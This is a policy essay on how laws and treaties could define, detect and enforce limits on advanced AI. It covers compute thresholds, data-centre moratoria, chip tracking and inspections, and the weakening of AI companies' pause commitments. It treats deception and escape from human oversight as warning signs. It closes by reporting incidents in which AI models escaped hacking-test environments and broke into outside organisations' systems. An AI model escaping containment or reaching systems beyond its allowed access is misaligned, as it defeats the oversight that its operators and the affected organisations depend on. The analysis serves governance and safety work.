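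Hernandez mainly criticizes definitions by outcome, such as "AI that could lead to human extinction". Only the extinction itself would conclusively prove that a system meets this definition, and then nobody would be left to enforce the law. The second half of the bill's definition, which covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, has the same weakness. In principle it applies before any harm occurs, but no laboratory can test for that ability directly.

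### Banning the precursors

Hernandez wants the law to name measurable warning signs and hold developers liable for reaching them, whatever they intended. The proposal is modeled on the numbers in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These numbers are less like bans than Hernandez suggests. Inspectors use the first two to decide how closely to watch a country's material, and the third comes from voluntary export guidelines. The numbers have lasted for decades mainly because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly. Hernandez's examples for AI are autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, and nobody has a comparable number for any of them.

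The Sanders–Casar bill has its own list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call and Reason's critique both describe a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because almost any chatbot can deceive humans, since it will write a convincing lie for a novelist who asks for one. A regulator could watch for deception and investigate the worrying cases, but a flat ban would need qualifications such as "systematically" or "to escape oversight" to exclude the novelist's chatbot, and each qualification would need a test.

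Britain's proposed ban relies even more on precursors. The campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft makes no comparison with human intelligence.

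This definition avoids the argument about what "human performance" means. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician would be legal as long as it posed no threat to the state. But a hacking program might count as a superintelligence if it could shut down police communications, even if it could do nothing else. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel has also argued for, counts a system as a superintelligence only if it can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". That would exclude the hacking program, but a court would find international stability no easier to measure than human intelligence.

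Prosecutors would seldom need to prove that a system met the draft's main definition, because the draft also lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Under the draft, a system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently", and a human who rubber-stamps the system's decisions does not make it less independent. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data, and explain to Parliament why the precautions were adequate and no broader than necessary. They would have to review that explanation at least every six months.

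Developing a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk would be a crime. If a developer's work led to a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial, but would still have to decide whether the developer had acted unreasonably. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful. An individual could receive a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

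A court could apply this more easily than "exceeds human cognition", because an expert can compare a model's hacking ability before and after training. But the rule covers far more than superintelligence. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it, so nearly every improved general-purpose model would trigger the presumption. The draft also treats work designed to improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and it rules out good intentions as a defence. Read literally, the draft could send someone to prison for life for training an AI to find security flaws in a hospital's network. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend depends on such tools.

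ControlAI might accept much of this breadth, since it wants to stop AI well before superintelligence. But a member of Parliament who voted for the bill would be voting for a near-freeze on general-purpose AI, whatever the bill is called. The British government opposes the bill and is exploring narrower measures on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

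### Limits on data centres

In March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced a bill with a far more concrete subject. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S.4214, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. A site would count as an AI data centre in either of two ways:

- its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale"; or
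- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

The second test is clear. An engineer could apply it from the building plans without having to assess intelligence. To prevent an obvious evasion, the bill also counts adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data centre, but it does not specify whether a fibre-optic cable between sites in two towns would connect them.

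The test is clear partly because its criteria do not include AI use. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that the American government uses to study its nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts. The moratorium would bar its operators from upgrading it, even if it never ran an AI model.

At the same time, 20 megawatts is enough to train a powerful model. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a site just below the limit could power about 14,000 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier for a modern chip, they would perform roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, probably more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The bill presumably includes the words "at scale" to cover such a site, but it doesn't define them, so the hardest cases would still depend on a vague phrase.

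A moratorium on building data centres would not ban any level of ability, because the owners of existing centres could keep training better models. At the rate MIRI's researchers cite, better methods are worth a threefold increase in computation each year. If the computation in the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a complete freeze on hardware would reduce the combined annual gain from twelvefold to threefold. An improvement equivalent to 10,000 times as much computation would then take about 8.4 years instead of 3.7. The slowdown might be larger in practice, because researchers also need computers to discover better methods.

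The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that the federal government approves AI products before release. Others concern electricity bills, the climate, union jobs, local consent and sharing AI's profits with workers. Several are at least as hard to define as superintelligence. For example, Congress would have to ensure that a new data centre "does not exacerbate the threat of climate change". Few large buildings could meet that condition if a court read it strictly. Deciding when to end the moratorium would therefore require political judgment, even though it would begin with a measurement.

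The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term. It defines what it forbids more clearly than the superintelligence bill does, but is much less clear about the consequences of a violation.

### Why a fixed number of FLOP decays

A threshold for training computation is a compromise between the other two kinds of rule. It applies to one model at a time, unlike a rule about buildings, and a company can calculate whether a planned model will reach it. The Sanders–Casar bill uses one for its temporary pause. According to Stan, work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop when the law took effect, and could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from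 the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

About 2,900 modern chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days. Leading models of early 2026 probably took a hundred times as much computation, so the pause would also affect many companies behind the frontier.

Better training methods weaken any such number over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / 3ᵗ after *t* years. It slips under a threshold *T* when

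*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln 3.

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would therefore take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). The next table applies the same formula to a leading model of early 2026, assuming it took 10²⁷ FLOP. It shows how many years would pass before someone could train an equally capable model while staying below each threshold.

| Threshold | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Fivefold a year |
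|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar pause) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's treaty) | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

At the middle rate, new models with the abilities of early 2026 would fall below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold in 2028 and the Sanders–Casar threshold in 2030. They would fall below MIRI's threshold in 2032, or later if the treaty's limits on research worked.

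The three rates roughly cover the uncertainty in the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was five to 14 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), attributes most of the gains in that period to methods that save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones, above all the switch to the transformer. If this pattern continues, a low threshold like MIRI's would decay more slowly than the table suggests.

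Prices have been falling faster. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. That figure measures the cost of using a model, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so 13 should not replace the 3 in the formula. A better reason to expect faster decay is that AI now does part of the research. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, a threefold yearly reduction would become ninefold, and a hundredfold reduction would take 2.1 years.

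A fixed number also becomes too strict in one respect. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations for models that nobody considers dangerous. They would then need the department's permission even for mediocre models trained inefficiently, while developers of capable models trained with fewer operations would not.

### What the count leaves out

Even when it first takes effect, a threshold measures only part of what makes a system capable. A model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering, or if many copies work together. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. A thousand copies producing 50 tokens a second for a month would use 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, none of which would count under a rule on training. Aguirre's separate cap on how fast a model runs would not apply either, because the copies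 together would use only 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Training a model of 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the level MIRI would prohibit. If some of those tokens are worked solutions written by a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the small model can acquire some of the large one's skill without the computation needed to discover it.

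Drafters could add the large model's training to the small model's total. But the internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new model learns partly from older ones, and a strict version of this rule would put nearly every developer over the limit. A workable version would apply only to deliberate distillation, so a court would have to consider the developer's intent as well as the training total.

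New methods are the most serious gap, because a drafter cannot list techniques that nobody has invented. A definition based on ability would cover a dangerous system however its developer made it. This is the best reason to keep such a definition in the law despite its vagueness.

### Adjusting the number and combining the tests

A legislature can let an agency change the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it lets the European Commission change that figure. MIRI's treaty and ControlAI's draft would also let officials revise their technical limits.

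A regulator can adjust a compute threshold as methods improve, but would have to lower it quickly. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years to cover the same abilities. Today, performing 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days takes 2,900 chips, while 1.2 × 10²³ takes only 36. The agency would go from supervising a few dozen companies to supervising university departments. Lowering the threshold therefore keeps the definition current for a while, but makes violations harder to detect. It also gives the industry a reason to lobby the agency, since an agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it.

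Combining tests is more promising because each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Under the EU law, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the dangerous abilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of other evidence. Regulators then use computation to decide which developers have to answer questions, and the model's abilities to decide what happens next.

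How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. Suppose a compute threshold misses 20% of dangerous models, a capability test misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent. If the law stops any model flagged by either test, only 6% of the dangerous ones get through. If it stops only models flagged by both, 44% get through. The either-test rule also stops more harmless models, and independence is a generous assumption, because a new training method might defeat both tests at once. Even so, a law can tolerate a poor test much better under that rule than when it requires both tests to flag a model.

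The remaining option is to slow the decay by restricting research, as MIRI's treaty would. This requires another definition, and ControlAI's draft attempts one for automated AI research, which it would ban with the same maximum penalties as superintelligence. The ban covers AI that acts with "material autonomy" in designing experiments, training models, producing training data or developing specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it influences the goals or methods of the research and no human specified or approved them before each important stage.

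Human approval would be a sensible way to separate a research assistant from a replacement for researchers if it involved careful review. But an AI could write fifty research plans overnight, and an engineer could approve them all the next morning with little scrutiny. The draft's rule against rubber-stamping applies to the four precursor skills and not to research. One added sentence could extend the rule, but a court would still have to decide how carefully the engineer must read the plans.

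## Whether violations can be detected

Some violations would be hard to prove, such as an engineer approving fifty research plans without reading them. A large training run is easier to prove because it needs many specialised chips, so most plans for verifying limits on AI start by locating those chips.

These chips are expensive, give off a lot of heat and come from very few companies. The Nvidia H100, which researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, cost about $31,000 in 2025. It draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare with what an average American home uses. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors they contain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make nearly all the high-speed memory. China is building its own supply chain.

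Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure nobody uses monitored chips for anything forbidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter. That matters because, as Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in registered data centres but only 20% of those in secret ones, a government planning a violation would build a secret one. Baker and colleagues analyse more than 20 ways of checking and arrange them in six layers. Each layer uses a different kind of method to cover the whole task of verification, so one layer can catch what another misses.

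### Tracking new chips

MIRI's treaty would have monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a registered data centre. Countries would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory the monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

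No such system exists, but building one would not require new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could work today because there are few factories to watch and nobody could currently build a secret factory able to make frontier chips. They assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Tracking newly sold AI chips would cover most of the world's AI computing power fairly soon. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the first two years of tracking would make up about 84% of all the computing power sold up to then (1 − 1/2.5²). But the other 16% would be all the AI chips sold before tracking began. Scher and colleagues argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more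 than their share, because a secret project needs only enough chips for one forbidden run.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Analysts working from public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think a determined search could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million with no known owner. The analysts had matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, but they had looked for just the largest sites.

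Satellites are good at finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the same pattern is likely to appear elsewhere because smaller sites use the same sort of cooling as ordinary commercial buildings.

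How useful satellites are therefore depends on the limit that inspectors have to verify. The next table uses the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Training limit | Proposed in | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap | 290,000 | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 29,000 | Very probably |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders–Casar pause | 2,900 | Not reliably |
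| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's treaty | 290 | Very unlikely |

MIRI's limit is so low that a training run exceeding it could fit in a building nobody would notice from above. Aguirre's cap is much looser, but a government could check from space whether a rival had a site large enough to break it.

The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

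Inside its own borders, a government has much better tools than satellites. It can require owners to register their chips, demand sales records from distributors, check electricity bills, and question the technicians who build and cool data centres. It can also offer to buy chips or house them cheaply. An appendix to MIRI's treaty sets a timetable for this search, starting with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each row would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, under the drafters' assumptions.

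| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found | Time to reach the treaty's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its row could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the row could finish sooner, so the timetable reduces the risk of a last-minute run but doesn't remove it. Because nobody could find all the big sites in a day, the timetable also depends on governments having located them before the treaty takes effect, as Scher and colleagues expect.

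A foreign government that suspects cheating has fewer options. It can use satellites, spies, informants and spot checks of sales records, or ask for a short-notice inspection. If the treaty's council agreed, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A day is too short to move thousands of chips past people watching the gates. But the treaty allows only 20 such inspections in each country each year. If 1,000 buildings were equally suspect and one contained the violation, 20 inspections would have a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would need a tip to narrow the search.

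Several weak sources of information can add up to a strong one, given time. If satellites, financial records and informants each had an independent 30% chance per year of exposing a secret site, at least one would succeed within a year 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and within three years 96% of the time. Over a single run of a hundred days, the chance is only about 25%. These figures are invented and independence is a generous assumption, but they show why it helps to catch a secret project while it is still buying chips and fitting out a building.

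### Sixteen chips

MIRI's treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without registering them. An H100 performs 989 × 10¹² operations a second, or about 10¹⁵, when it works with 16-bit numbers. If the chips sustained half of that, all 16 together would perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At this rate they would take about two weeks to reach the treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

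The wait of several years applies only to one small cluster working alone. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that training spread over many small sites could exceed the treaty's cap even if no site had more than 16 chips' worth of computing power. Rahman also works at MIRI, so this correction comes from the treaty's own side. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, encouraging whistleblowers, and setting the registration limit by memory as well as speed. The treaty's definition of a cluster does include a memory limit, but the treaty asks countries to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips. Its drafters also decided against registering every chip, which looks like a mistake given Rahman's result.

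### What smuggling suggests about chip tracking

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smuggling has shown how easy it is to lose track of chips when nobody monitors them after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

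Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first used court cases and news reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second used the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the volumes they handled. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close for a black market. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000.

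The most uncertain number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

According to the arithmetic in the table of training limits, 290,000 H100s could train a leading model of early 2026 in a hundred days. So even Epoch AI's low estimate would be enough chips for a frontier training run if one organisation had them all in one place. But the evidence points to many buyers, with orders ranging from a handful of chips to several thousand, although the largest alleged schemes involved tens of thousands.

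Public records can reveal smuggling, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At 2025 prices, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, long after most of those servers would have gone into use.

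A treaty should do better than the current chip restrictions, which only one side enforces. A dealer in China can legally resell restricted chips. Under MIRI's treaty, both governments would have promised to track chips, and monitoring would start at the factory. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence of what might happen if one country tried to impose a limit on another, or if one partner secretly changed its mind, than of what willing partners could achieve.

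### Inside a registered data centre

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. Under MIRI's treaty, the operator of a data centre would declare each job. Inspectors would check the declarations against what they saw on site, camera footage, and meter readings for power, heat and network traffic. An operator that declared light use while the centre drew full power would have to explain the difference.

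Training and ordinary use differ mainly in how much the chips communicate. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the same model, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question largely on its own. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would still let a company run existing models but would make it impractical to train a large one. Scher and colleagues base this on the training methods of 2025. The restriction would be less effective against newer methods that need less communication. Greater reliance on reinforcement learning would also weaken it, because a model trained that way spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers.

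Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a record of its jobs, and inspectors rerun a random sample on chips they trust to see whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the records false, 300 reruns would catch the operator about 95% of the time. This makes it risky to hide a large training run among legitimate jobs, but it doesn't help with chips that the operator never declared.

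If other methods fail, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, which is much simpler than working out what they are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they conclude that monitored data centres can be kept within the rules. But people would lose whatever the chips were doing for them. Better monitoring tools are valuable largely because they would let more chips keep running.

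Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to inspect. They may hold far more than 16 chips' worth of computing power for reasons unrelated to AI, and no government wants foreign inspectors inside them. The treaty would allow less physical access to these sites and more automated monitoring. Governments may not accept any other arrangement, but inspectors would see the least at the sites where a state could most easily hide a secret project.

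### Checks built into the chips

A chip that could report its own location and use would reduce the need for inspectors. Some of the parts already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 chip has counters that record how many operations it performs, as well as secure hardware that could be used to verify its location. James Petrie and colleagues have designed a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would monitor every instruction and enforce a limit on total computation. But the same survey cites an assessment that such mechanisms have a low level of readiness, with no working prototypes.

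A chip's location is much easier to check than its use. A trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show whether a chip sold to Malaysia was still in the region, but not what it was computing.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The checks could be inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical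 discussions that of course the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so he isn't neutral, but his account is plausible because the necessary hardware is already in the chips. Senators are considering the bill as part of the annual defence package. In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

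A location check that stops smugglers might not stop a government. Scher and colleagues think current chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a determined state, and existing chips would need a software update before they could report their location. They adopt an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a state would take two to five years to develop. Refitting existing chips might then take one or two years, or replacing them about four, so the whole process might take three to nine years.

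| Part of the scheme | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Possible with existing methods, but nobody has set it up |
| Finding sites of more than about 10,000 chips | Works now, unless a state is hiding them |
| Finding much smaller sites | Depends on records, informants and inspections |
| Inspectors, cameras and meters in data centres | Available, but most sites would need new equipment |
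| Chips that report their location | Hardware exists in some chips, software still needed |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | No working prototype, three to nine years away |

A government that wanted to verify a limit in 2027 would therefore have to rely on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal tools did not exist, but that physical access to data centres could often take their place. This makes verification at large sites more a political problem than a technical one, because governments know how to inspect a building but may refuse to let anyone in.

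### Verifying limits on research

Research is harder to verify than training because there may be no large computing cluster to find. Under MIRI's treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's home government could observe. Auditors from both countries would also be stationed in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research, such as former AI companies.

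About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and 175 interviewers could talk to all of them every year if each saw two people a day for 200 days. But nobody could interview everyone with at least basic technical knowledge of AI, a group that Scher and colleagues estimate at millions or tens of millions of people. Interviews are also weak evidence, because someone who has worked out a better training method can choose not to mention it, and the auditor may not recognise it in a file of ordinary-looking code.

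The code used in approved training runs could provide indirect evidence of forbidden research. The treaty permits only listed methods in medium-sized runs, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done such research. This check might catch a careless company but not a team that kept its discovery for later.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about such teams. The treaty would punish retaliation against them, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year. A project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance. A government would choose people it trusted, so the real chances might be lower, but the larger project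 would still be much more likely to leak.

Advances in AI make violations harder to detect. If AI lets 20 people do work that used to take 200, a leak becomes less likely and inspectors have fewer people to interview or offer asylum, even though the research is just as dangerous. Inspectors would have to examine how the project uses its AI models, which is even harder.

### Verifying how people use existing models

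Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether someone is using an old one for a forbidden purpose. A model that helps a customer write accounting software and a model that helps design its own successor may run on the same chips, at the same power, with similar network traffic. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to read the words and code that pass through the model, or have a program do it.

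AI companies already do some of this, for example to catch customers who want help with biological weapons. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they miss. Baker and colleagues warn that testing a company's public products would not reveal large-scale use that the company keeps private, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research.

Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to improve later ones would depend on this kind of check. A regulator would need to know what the company's own engineers asked the model to do during the wait. It could learn this from complete logs, provided that the company could not alter them and the regulator had enough staff or trustworthy software to examine them. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could also ask the engineers. Companies would object that the logs contained their most valuable secrets. This objection has some merit,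 because the log of an AI research project is close to a full description of the research.

Such monitoring is at least possible while a model's weights stay on its developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model without keeping a log, and the authorities would have to find those chips before they could check anything else.

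## What makes companies comply

Inspectors who find a violation still need a way to make the company stop. For most of frontier AI's short history, the main restraint has been companies' own promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all published policies under which they would hold back a dangerous model until their safeguards were good enough, and all three have since rewritten them. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine the companies, and in November a group of nonprofits asked a Californian court to stop them.

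### Promises to pause

Anthropic made its promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

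The early revisions were small. In May 2025, Anthropic made what it called a "minor revision" to which thieves its third-level security had to keep out. The standard had explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision exempted both sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders. Such details matter because the strictness of a promise to pause until safeguards are ready depends on which safeguards are required.

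In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to keep what worked and be more transparent and accountable. PC Gamer put the reason more bluntly in its headline, saying that a pause was basically pointless "when everybody else is blazing ahead".

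Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The rest mainly covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has therefore moved from something like a self-imposed conditional moratorium to something closer to disclosure.

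The argument about competitors has some merit. If one of several companies stops, the others carry on, so the world gains little safety and the company that stopped loses customers and influence. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. Either it had not thought through what it might lose by keeping the promise, or it expected rivals and governments to follow and they didn't. In both cases, people who had relied on the promise had little means of holding the company to it.

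OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document". According to Fortune (2025), the company said at the time that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it decided that it could release high-risk models with adequate safeguards. For models at the highest level, Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not the company planned to release them. But Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

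OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies the changes by arguing that safety will depend more on real-world safeguards as models improve. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a well-guarded model. The exception for rivals needs a different argument, that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But the second model still adds some risk, especially if criminals can get past its safeguards more easily.

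Meta (2025) was the most direct of the three. It said "we will stop development" if a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta replaced the instruction "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as more rigorous, and in some ways it is. The policy covers loss of human control, which the first version left out. A model now counts as critical if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is easier to show than that it would uniquely enable one. In 2025 Meta considered only outcomes nobody could already bring about with existing tools, so a dangerous model from a rival might have excused Meta's own. The 2026 version closes that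 loophole by leaving general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

Meta's policy is less clear than before about what happens after a model reaches the critical level. In one passage, Meta allows development to continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels", but in another it does so only if safeguards have reduced them to moderate or lower. Meta's own executives assign the risk level.

| Company | Original promise | Latest published policy |
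|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | July 2026: roadmap, risk reports and outside review |
| OpenAI | 2023: release nothing above medium risk | April 2025, now under revision: release high-risk models with safeguards, and safeguard critical ones during development |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a critical-risk model if it cannot reduce the risk | April 2026: continue developing such a model only with safeguards |

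Promises break down easily when they depend on competitors keeping theirs. Suppose each of five companies, left to itself, would have an 80% chance of keeping a promise to pause, and each feels free to carry on as soon as one of the others does. The chance that the pause holds is then only about 33% (0.8⁵). The percentages are invented, but the effect is one reason Amodei now wants a law that slows every company.

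A law can also give a company's own promises some legal force. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. But the company writes the plan, so the threat of a fine may lead it to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company try out strict rules without legal risk, but it may also leave regulators able to enforce only the less demanding one.

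### The break-ins of 2026

These policies faced a serious test in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the three incidents to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments.

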